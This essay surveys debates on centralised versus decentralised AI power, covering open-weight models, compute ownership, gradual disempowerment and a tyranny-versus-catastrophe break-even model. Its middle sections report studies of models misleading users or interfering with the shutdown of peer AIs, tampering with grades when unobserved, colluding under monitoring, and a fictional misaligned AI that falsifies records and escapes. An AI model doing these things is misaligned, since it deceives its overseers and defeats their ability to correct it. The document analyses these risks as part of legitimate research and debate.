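Distributed defense requires the defending AIs to be about as capable as the AI they are defending against. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he fears that aligned AIs six months behind would lose. Davidson replied that six months matters little when robots and factories take years to build. The importance of a six-month gap depends largely on how much AI has sped up research. In *AI 2027*, the first superhuman AI researcher makes AI research 25 times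 as fast, so six months at that speed would be worth more than 12 years of ordinary progress.

The AIs must also have different faults, which requires fairly independent training. Demski doubted that even hundreds of leading companies would train their AIs independently enough, since they would all use similar methods and data. Every frontier model cheated in British tests, which supports his view.

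The AIs should also have different goals, so that each has a reason to stop the others. Continuations' *A Dark Forest of ASIs* argues that superintelligent AIs might deter one another much as nuclear powers do. An AI that gathered too many resources would invite attack, so each AI would stay small and hidden. This is plausible, but this deterrence would mainly protect the AIs. Humans would be safe only if harming them also provoked an attack from another AI.

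Finally, the AIs must not be able to gain by colluding against humans. Yudkowsky expects that many equally capable AIs would cooperate well enough to act as one. Lukas Finnveden thought that several superintelligences, all misaligned, would probably overthrow humanity and divide its resources. Another commenter suggested that humans could offer one of the AIs a better deal. If three AIs would each get a third of everything by colluding, humans might offer one of them 80% to defeat the other two.

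Suppose each of the three AIs thinks a joint takeover has a 60% chance of success, which would give it a third of the world's future resources, and that failure would leave it with nothing. Its expected share is then 20%. To win over an AI that wants as much as possible, humans would have to offer more than 20%, or more than 40% if it thought they were only 50% likely to keep their promise. An AI that would be almost content with 1% would accept much less. If it thought humans were 90% likely to keep their promise, it would prefer their offer of 1% to a 60% chance of a third.

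Davidson thought humans had an advantage here because they have courts and a habit of honoring contracts, while the conspirators would be lying and breaking the law and so have little reason to trust each other. Only one conspirator would have to inform on the rest. Finnveden favored trying such deals but didn't expect them to work reliably. He doubted that humans would credibly offer a large share, and thought they probably couldn't tell which AI was being honest once AIs passed some level of ability.

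AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a world that meets some of these conditions. Three American companies are a month apart in AI development, and one of them succeeds in aligning its AI. The government has this AI and a misaligned one test each other. The aligned AI tells the truth, but the misaligned one is more capable, alters its own records and casts suspicion on its rival, so human scientists can't be sure which to believe. The president shuts down the misaligned AI anyway, but a copy has already escaped. The aligned AI eventually accepts a deal to avoid war, and two misaligned AIs get three quarters of the universe.

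This is fiction, and its author is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. But it makes a good case that one aligned AI among several might save humanity and still lose most of what humanity could have had. It also identifies a handicap for the aligned AI, which has to obey the law and ask permission while its opponents don't.

### Do today's AI systems report each other?

The available evidence is mostly discouraging. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, tested eight American and Chinese models in situations where another AI might be shut down. All eight sometimes protected the other AI without being asked, for example by misleading the user or interfering with the shutdown. They did this most often for AIs that had cooperated with them before, in up to 99% of cases, but they also protected some they identified as uncooperative.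 Fortune (2026) reported that some models graded another AI honestly when they thought people were watching and tampered with the scores when they thought nobody was.

These models may have been imitating the loyalty found in human writing rather than conspiring, an explanation described in a separate Fortune article (2026). The researchers also suggested a general reluctance to harm other agents. A model that is merely reluctant to see another switched off might still report one that was planning to kill people, though these experiments didn't test that. But it would be a poor inspector, because most inspections happen long before anything so obvious.

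Monitoring the AIs doesn't necessarily solve this. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that telling AI agents they were being monitored generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one case, an agent given a hint to collude colluded more when told its thoughts would be monitored, though its written reasoning looked no more suspicious. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests using separate AI overseers with no stake in the outcome, which would check results as well as messages. That seems sensible, but an overseer with no assigned stake may still not be impartial, since the models in the shutdown tests protected other AIs without being told to.

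### If one developer suddenly pulls ahead

Even AIs that watched each other honestly might be unable to restrain one that suddenly became far more capable. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin distinguished three kinds of growth. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, one that is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If growth speeds up as an AI becomes more capable, the lead widens. The worst case is a single discovery, such as a way to get 100 times as much out of the same chips, because whoever makes the discovery can use it to find the remaining improvements before anyone else.

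To see how a lead can widen, suppose an AI's growth rate is proportional to its ability. The follower starts with an ability of 1 and grows at 10% a month, while the leader starts at 1.1 and grows at 11%:

| Months | Follower | Leader | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 times |
| 8 | 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 times |
| 9 | 10 | 110 | 11 times |

The race looks close for most of this period. Real growth would eventually run into limits on chips and electricity, which this simple model ignores, but the leader might not need that long.

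Millidge (2026) thinks a single AI is unlikely to break away from the others. He expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns, hardware to limit growth, and close rivals to catch up before any AI gets far ahead. He also expects weaker AIs to band together against one that threatened to dominate. He still doesn't think a world of many AIs would be safe, because competition could gradually erode human values.

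The prospect of one side jumping ahead could be dangerous even if neither side did. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander imagines that China expects America to reach superintelligence three months before China does. China might then consider attacking American data centers while it still could. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* concludes that people must keep a takeover by a single AI from ever looking plausible.

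Buterin concedes that defense is unrealistic when one developer gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants AI to spread widely, opposes racing to beat China, and supports slowing down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Air filters and verified software do nothing to stop a developer from pulling ahead, so his program needs something else to preserve the balance. A hardware treaty could help, but it requires some of the central control that decentralists distrust.

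### Open models behind stronger closed ones

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Alexander, who is neutral on whether to ban open-weight models, argues that they pose only a limited threat of takeover, even though anyone can remove their safety training. He writes that the best closed models have been about six months ahead for several years and will probably stay there. If the closed models are aligned, they will have six months to warn people and prepare before an equally capable open model appears, and they will still be stronger than that model when it does.

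He was more worried in 2016, when OpenAI planned to publish its work. He assumed then that anyone with the algorithms could run a frontier lab. Improving a model now takes so much compute that most people who download one can only use it.

His argument depends on the closed models being aligned, and he says nobody yet knows how to align AI. If the leading closed model were misaligned, its six-month lead would help the attacker, which is what Kokotajlo fears. The argument also only partly supports the decentralists, because it favors leaving open models alone for now but relies for protection on a few companies that keep stronger models to themselves.

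Alexander also doubts that open models can stay unrestricted in the long run. He expects governments to ban them after the first serious misuse and is willing to wait for that, but he wouldn't wait for a warning from a superintelligence, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

### Neither one project nor many

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think both sides of this argument are too hopeful. Their 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares argues that developers grow AI instead of carefully crafting it, so they can't predict or control its goals, and that people won't get a second try with a superintelligence.

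On this view, a government monopoly would fail just as a private company would, because it would use the same methods. Many rival projects would fail too, because none would know how to build an aligned AI and their misaligned AIs could cooperate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers, likewise finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in a lightly regulated race, in an American national project, and in a standoff where countries sabotage each other's AI. The only course it finds acceptable is for the world to build an "off switch" for dangerous AI development and then halt that development.

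Soares wants an international ban on research toward superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree with decentralists that nobody should trust a single project with the strongest AI, but a ban needs inspectors, chip controls and governments willing to enforce it. Their case is much stronger if alignment is nearly impossible with current methods. If even one leading developer could align its AI and keep up with the rest, the defenders Buterin describes could trust that developer to build their defenses.

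## Do open models in fact spread power?

Most decentralists don't want the world to depend on finding one trustworthy developer. They usually propose making strong models open-weight, so that people can use AI without anyone's permission. This clearly gives users some independence from the companies that sell AI, but it is much less certain that it gives them enough power to stand up to a big company or a government.

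### A model nobody can switch off

Alex Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), he imagines a dissident in a country such as Iran who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where spies or rogue employees could steal them, and the company might hand them over if a government asked. If she runs an open-weight model on her laptop, her plans stay on the laptop. She also doesn't need a credit card from a reputable bank, a requirement that Gladstein says excludes billions of people from closed services.

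This dissident is imaginary, but the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, including Venezuela's Leopoldo López and Afghanistan's Roya Mahboob. Gladstein has seen activists use AI to write apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet is down. These examples are stronger evidence that AI helps activists than that they need open models.

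He also overstates one advantage when he writes that no one can stop people from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face, which China has blocked since 2023. But one person who gets around the block can pass the file to others on a memory stick, which nobody can do with a closed service.

Gladstein admits that running a model on one's own device is still at an early stage. Models small enough for a phone are too weak to act as the personal agents that activists need, so for now his argument applies mostly to people with good computers.

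Open weights also protect users who have nothing to hide. When Anthropic shut off two models in June 2026 to comply with the government's order, its customers lost access immediately. A hospital running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. Companies can also restrict customers for their own reasons, as Anthropic did when it weakened its model for people improving a competitor's model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, adds that Anthropic could do this without telling them and that it reversed course after researchers objected.

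An open model can restrain the companies selling closed ones even if few customers use it. A provider that snoops or raises prices has more to fear if its customers can easily leave. At present, three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI through online connections in their working systems, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which signed the July letter in favor of open weights.

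### How far behind are open models?

Leaving a closed provider is easier if the open alternative is nearly as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this by taking each open model's score on a broad index of ability and finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the leaders were:

| Model | Score | Days since a closed model reached this score |
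|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | Not applicable |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, from China | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 323 | 177 |

Epoch AI's own index showed a similar average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the lag in hacking was six to seven months in October.

For a business choosing a supplier, a three-month lag is a small sacrifice for independence. But these figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Someone inside a lab who wanted to seize power would use its best model, released or not, so the lag that matters for tyranny is probably longer.

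### What it takes to run one

Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 1.1 terabytes, which would take 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip cost $25,000, the chips alone would cost $350,000. Users can store the weights less precisely and use fewer chips, but the model's output usually gets somewhat worse.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests how much performance people lose with cheaper equipment. In September, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on another index. The best that fit on one server was ten points behind, and the best that fit on a single graphics chip was 23 behind. When Mozilla surveyed about 1,400 developers, 27% named high computing costs as an obstacle to using open models, more than any other obstacle. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

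Small models do improve quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less of their release. If that trend holds, Gladstein's dissident could soon run a model as good as today's best on a gaming computer, but by then the police would have a better one.

Most people will probably let someone else run the model. The host can then read their questions, so they lose the privacy that Gladstein cares about. They still have some protection against being cut off, because many companies can host the same open model, and some will be in other countries.

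### Who owns the chips?

Releasing a model gives everyone the same software but doesn't change who owns the hardware that runs it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, by Epoch AI's count of leading chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips rather than own them, and Epoch AI thinks the top labs together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Plenty of compute was therefore available to others, which helps the decentralist case. But the same five companies own much of that compute, and a government could put pressure on all of them.

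Suppose a company has a million chips and a university has 100. After both download a strong open model, the company can run 10,000 times as many copies. The university is still much better off than before, when it had no strong model. How much the remaining gap matters depends on the job. One copy may be enough to check a contract or find the flaws in a small organization's software. In scientific research, or in a campaign to flood an election with propaganda, the side with so many more copies has an enormous advantage. So open models probably spread the ability to protect oneself more evenly than the ability to compete with the powerful.

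The company can also train the open model further and keep the improved version to itself. Anyone can use an open model, but whoever has the most compute can benefit most from it, and usually doesn't have to share anything in return.

### Who will keep releasing them?

Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. The widely cited $6 million figure for DeepSeek covered only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it. Very few organizations can afford to spend billions on a model and then give it away.

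Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, has suggested that open models would lead to "full AI communism." When critics pointed out that nobody called Linux communist, he replied that frontier AI needs far more capital than ordinary software. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* answers that the internet also needed vast investment in cables and data centers. It did, but the companies that laid the cables could charge for their use. A developer that publishes its weights has to make money another way, such as by selling chips or cloud services, and may stop publishing when that no longer pays.

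Chinese companies supply many of the models people use. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight. Mozilla reports that seven of those eight were Chinese.

The Chinese government could stop these companies from publishing more. In July it talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warned against treating Xi's call for openness as settled policy.

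In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that technology already public through open source would be exempt. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not online access to them. Depending on how officials applied such a rule, foreigners might be able to use a new Chinese model online but not hold a copy, and holding a copy is what makes open weights a check on power. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but wants others to know that it can.

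Nobody can recall the open models already released, but if all developers stopped releasing new ones, the lag behind closed models would grow by a day every day. If Chinese developers had stopped before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro and the other models ahead of Ergo, the best open models in early December would have been about six months behind instead of three.

Distribution is also becoming more concentrated. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and wouldn't require Nvidia's chips. If he broke that promise, users could move their models elsewhere, but they would lose the site where people look for them. When Huang resigned as Nvidia's head, a position he later returned to, people in the industry feared that American support for open weights would dwindle,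 according to Journal of Democracy. Open models are not a very secure way to spread power if they depend this much on who runs one chip company.

### The letters of July 2026

Huang had become the best-known champion of open weights that summer, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on businesses' use of Chinese open models. On July 24, a group of 25 companies and organizations published Microsoft's open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, that competition keeps the gains from being concentrated in a few hands, and that customers who hold the weights can't be locked in to one provider. They also described a few closed models as single points of failure.

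The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and outside researchers make open models safer. They asked the government to expand access to compute, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

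Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face signed at the start. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing and would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google joined within days, leaving Anthropic the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 signatories had joined, including Amazon and SpaceX.

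Signing the letter required little, because it didn't commit anyone to release a model. Some signatories also stood to profit. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from companies like Nvidia.

Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27. He denied ever wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to this because the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

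Open models give citizens AI they can use, but they don't weaken a government that has a better model of its own. This is a serious problem for anyone who sees open models as a defense against tyranny.

Amodei also rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China and to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Such a test could block an open model but allow a closed one with the same abilities, because the closed model's developer can monitor its users. The rule would then leave fewer people in control of the strongest models, even though it applies to open and closed models alike.

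Amodei also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. He thinks this lets Chinese companies get within months of the American frontier with far fewer chips. The signatories consider distillation a normal technique and want the law to target only unlawful copying. If Amodei is right, open models owe part of their strength to the closed models they are supposed to keep in check, and they would fall further behind if closed developers learned to prevent distillation. His claim is plausible because China has a small share of the world's chips, though better algorithms could also explain much of how close its companies have come.

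By September, Mozilla was reporting that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. But Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, thinks the debate missed the point. He compares the July 24 letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of frontier companies organized four days later. More than 1,300 people signed it, asking the American government to support an international effort to slow AI down. Scott expects the two to be compatible, because customizable models would spread through the economy and public life while the few companies building the most advanced ones would help define the dangers and write the rules.

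He is right that neither proposal would take much power from those companies. Still, letting people choose among many slightly weaker models seems considerably better than making them rent from a few sellers.

### Shared research with safeguards

Some researchers want the public to have more than models to download. Konwinski proposes a "research commons" where scientists from many institutions would get frontier-scale compute, strong models and money from governments, donors and companies. He concedes that it wouldn't match the biggest labs' budgets, but hopes that limited resources would push researchers toward ideas the labs overlook. He also takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, and doesn't want openness whatever the risks.

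*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (Asawa and Gonzalez, June 2026) argues that open weights alone aren't enough. Nobody can enforce safeguards on a strong model after its release, so governments probably won't allow such releases. Weaker open models avoid that problem but leave the most important power with the labs. Private investors are also unlikely to fund enough truly open frontier models, because the returns are uncertain.

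Asawa and Gonzalez want nonprofit institutions that do frontier research themselves, train independent experts and advise governments. They compare AI with nuclear weapons. The public never had the blueprints, but independent scientists understood enough physics to warn people and challenge official policy. Fewer and fewer people outside the labs understand AI that well. Outside researchers can examine some models today, but the labs decide who gets access, what they study and when their access ends. Asawa and Gonzalez want proper rules for this access, so that trusted researchers could study a model's internals without the weights becoming public.

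The proposal would spread knowledge more than control. A regulator with its own experts is harder for the industry to capture, and a university that understands frontier models could tell the public when a company is lying about them. But activists and small businesses still wouldn't have the strongest models, and someone would have to choose the trusted researchers. Funding is also a difficulty. Asawa and Gonzalez note that frontier labs arguably began with similar aims and took on for-profit structures because research cost so much. They think permanent support from governments, companies and donors could prevent a repeat. It might, but a commons will find it hard to risk offending Microsoft or Congress if it rents its chips from one and gets its budget from the other.

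### Losing influence without a tyrant

Even if open models, cheap chips and public research spread AI widely, people could still lose power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads only if humans pass it on. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, these institutions will have less reason to serve people.

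Governments that get most of their revenue from oil often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, and used AI for its police and army, would depend on its citizens even less and could neglect them too.

This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI seizing power. Suppose companies that let AI make their decisions grow by 10% a year, while those that keep humans in charge grow by 5%. If the first group starts with a tenth of the economy, it will have more than half after 50 years, even if no company switches. In practice, many would switch to avoid losing to competitors. The changes could also reinforce each other, as AI-run companies use their wealth to influence laws and AI-made media persuades people that all is well.

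Open models make it harder for one company to control everyone, but they may also speed up the replacement of people by AI, because they make it cheaper for every employer and ministry. Good alignment wouldn't necessarily help, since an AI that faithfully serves a company will take its workers' jobs if asked to.

The outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a healthy democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. People who keep their votes and own shares in the AI economy might similarly keep control of it. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what would happen if a government could do without its people's work and taxes.

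Centralized control is not an obvious solution, because a government with a monopoly on AI would need its citizens even less than one that had to buy AI from others. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI can take over, and strengthening democratic institutions. A country that sets such limits alone may fall behind others. Protecting human influence could therefore require international rules on how people use AI, which is awkward for decentralists who hoped that spreading AI would be enough.

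## How should the danger of tyranny be weighed against that of rogue AI?

International limits on how people use AI would need someone to enforce them, so even a decentralist who wants such limits must decide how much risk of tyranny to accept for them.

### The break-even point

Centralized control is worth having if:

fall in catastrophe risk > rise in tyranny risk × r

Here r is how bad a lasting tyranny would be compared with an AI catastrophe, whether misuse or rogue AI caused it. If the two are equally bad, r is 1.

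Suppose control cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 6% and raises the chance of lasting tyranny from 2% to 8%. Control then removes 4 points of one risk and adds 6 points of the other, so it pays only if 4 is more than 6 × r. In other words, lasting tyranny has to be less than two thirds as bad as an AI catastrophe. These numbers are only illustrative, as are the variations below:

| Belief | Catastrophe risk | Tyranny risk | Control pays if r is below |
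|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10% → 6% | 2% → 8% | 0.67 |
| AI is very dangerous and control works | 50% → 20% | 2% → 8% | 5 |
| AI is very dangerous but control barely works | 50% → 49% | 2% → 8% | 0.17 |
| AI is hardly dangerous | 0.1% → 0.06% | 2% → 8% | 0.007 |
| Good safeguards prevent most abuse | 10% → 6% | 2% → 3% | 4 |

Most people would probably put r somewhere between 0.1 and 10. Their estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of thousands, so those estimates often settle the answer regardless of ethical views. But the answer should depend on how much control changes each risk, so even someone terrified of AI should reject control that barely reduces the danger.

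### What are the chances?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Among the 1,321 who estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher median, in the 40–60% range, for a similar question put to a Harvard audience before the event. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

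Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of over 95% for Yudkowsky, 10% for Buterin and less than 0.01% for LeCun. Buterin and LeCun both oppose a monopoly on AI, but Buterin has much more to prove in arguing against one because his estimate is more than a thousand times higher.

A good forecasting record doesn't show whose estimates of AI risk to believe. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the 38 questions resolved so far, accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad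 by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This is some reason to distrust the lowest estimates of risk, but forecasters who underestimated AI's progress could still be right about its danger.

The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. When the researchers asked for odds of "1 in X", after giving examples such as the chance of dying from lightning, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. titotal thinks such estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. That seems too pessimistic, since governments have to act on some view of the risk, but nobody should choose a policy that makes sense only if the risk is 5%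 rather than 3%.

Estimates of the chance of lasting tyranny are rarer and less well supported. 80,000 Hours arrives at about 0.3% for roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes it possible to entrench a regime permanently, a 25% chance that someone tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Caplan's estimate is 5% over a thousand years, or about 0.5% per century if the risk is constant.

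Multiplying the probabilities of steps like this can give a badly wrong answer if the steps are related. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones. Similarly, a leader might try to entrench his rule only once he was far ahead of everyone else, and then his chance of success could be much higher than 5%.

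Still, by the 80,000 Hours calculation, the total risk would be about 6% if every attempt succeeded. Control could therefore add six points, as in the original example, only by making success almost certain or attempts more common. A single world project might do that, but a national licensing office probably wouldn't.

### Experts who judged both dangers

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

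The experts' average estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 included:

| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Power centralization ranked fourth among the 24 risks in average severity, almost level with the top three. Of all the experts, 23.5% named it among their three greatest concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. So these experts took concentrated power about as seriously as misuse and loss of control.

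These figures are much higher than the earlier ones partly because the threshold for catastrophe is lower. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. "Power centralization" also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could be very bad without being tyranny. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. They also suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with harms that kill over 100 million people, not one million. If so, their scale greatly understates how serious lasting tyranny is.

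The study's most useful result for this comparison is that the experts expected practical measures to reduce all four risks, so such measures might involve no trade-off. But the researchers deliberately didn't specify the measures, so each expert could have imagined a different set, and few are likely to have imagined a government monopoly on AI. The study also didn't separate corporate power from government power.

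### Which beliefs separate the camps?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. They used language models to break each argument into premises and compare optimists' arguments with pessimists'. On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs of arguments with conflicting conclusions.

Beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40% of the underlying disagreements, forecasts for 26%, current facts for 19%, and values for only 11%. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AIs to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks AI will keep modifying itself and that people won't get a second chance after a failure.

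This is encouraging, because researchers can test beliefs about causes and check forecasts against events. But agreement was harder to reach when the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the forecasting tournament, brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues note that months of discussion did little to bring their views together, though the dispute was again traced mainly to forecasts and causes.

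However, podcast guests were mostly arguing about how dangerous AI is, not whether a government should control it. Values may matter more in the argument about government control, since people who agree that extinction is terrible can still disagree about whether tyranny is worse.

### When the risks move together

The break-even formula treats the two risks as separate, but both may depend on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. If AI progress was slow, the median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years. If progress was rapid, the median expert gave that catastrophe a 10% chance, and gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming a particular speed,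 the median expert expected about as many authoritarian countries among the ten largest economies as today.

An authoritarian turn can be reversed in a later generation, so the 25% figure is not the chance of a lasting tyranny. But if faster AI development increases the danger of both tyranny and rogue AI, slowing it could reduce both, provided that whoever enforces the slowdown doesn't gain too much power.

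The difficulty of alignment may push the risks in opposite directions. If alignment is hard, AI is more likely to escape human control. If it is easy, a dictator can have an AI that reliably obeys him. Suppose each case is equally likely:

| | Catastrophe risk | Tyranny risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 19% → 11% | 1% → 3% |
| Alignment is easy | 1% → 1% | 3% → 13% |
| Average | 10% → 6% | 2% → 8% |

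The averages are the same as in the original example. But if people could find out which case they were in before imposing control, they would impose it only if alignment was hard. The average catastrophe risk would still fall to 6%, while the average tyranny risk would rise only to 3%. Control would then be worthwhile even if tyranny was almost four times as bad as catastrophe.

This is a strong argument for keeping options open, for instance by building off switches into chips without using them yet. But it works only if the evidence arrives in time, and Bostrom warned that a dangerous technology might give only days of notice. An unused off switch can also tempt someone to abuse it. Leaving AI alone can close off options too, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A licensing law is easier to undo, unless the people who benefit from it have become strong enough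 to prevent its repeal.

### Whose government?

People's estimates of the tyranny risk depend heavily on which government they imagine in charge, so what sounds like a disagreement about AI may be a disagreement about politicians. Suppose two people agree that centralized control would cut catastrophe risk by four points. One trusts her government and thinks control would add one point of tyranny risk, so she should accept it unless tyranny is at least four times as bad as catastrophe. The other thinks it would add ten points, so he should accept it only if tyranny is less than 0.4 times as bad.

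An American who supports AI testing by Washington may be horrified by the same power in Beijing, and a Chinese official may feel the reverse. Within the United States, Pew Research Center polls have long shown that people tend to trust the federal government more when their own party holds the presidency. An AI authority could outlast many presidents, so its supporters should estimate the risk as though the politicians they trust least will eventually run it. Opponents should make the same assumption about private companies, whose leaders also change.

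### Is lasting tyranny as bad as extinction?

The philosopher Toby Ord counts some tyrannies as existential catastrophes even though people survive them. In a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, he explains that such a regime can qualify without lasting for millions of years, as long as it closes off almost all of humanity's potential for a worthy future. If that potential is intact when the regime ends, he calls the period a dark age instead.

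This matters for r because some tyrannies that look permanent will end. Suppose half the tyrannies in the original example are as bad as an AI catastrophe, and the other half end and do a tenth as much harm. Then r averages 0.55, and control is only just worthwhile. Whether the harm is permanent matters for AI catastrophes too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may recover even from a disaster that affects all of civilization, if enough of them survive with the means to rebuild and to govern themselves.

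Extinction is irreversible, but philosophers disagree about how much of its badness comes from the deaths and how much from the lost future. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, because it would also prevent all later generations from living. Permanent tyranny would allow those generations to live, so the comparison depends on what their lives would be like. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, centralized control is the better choice in the original example only if the future under tyranny is worth more than about 33.

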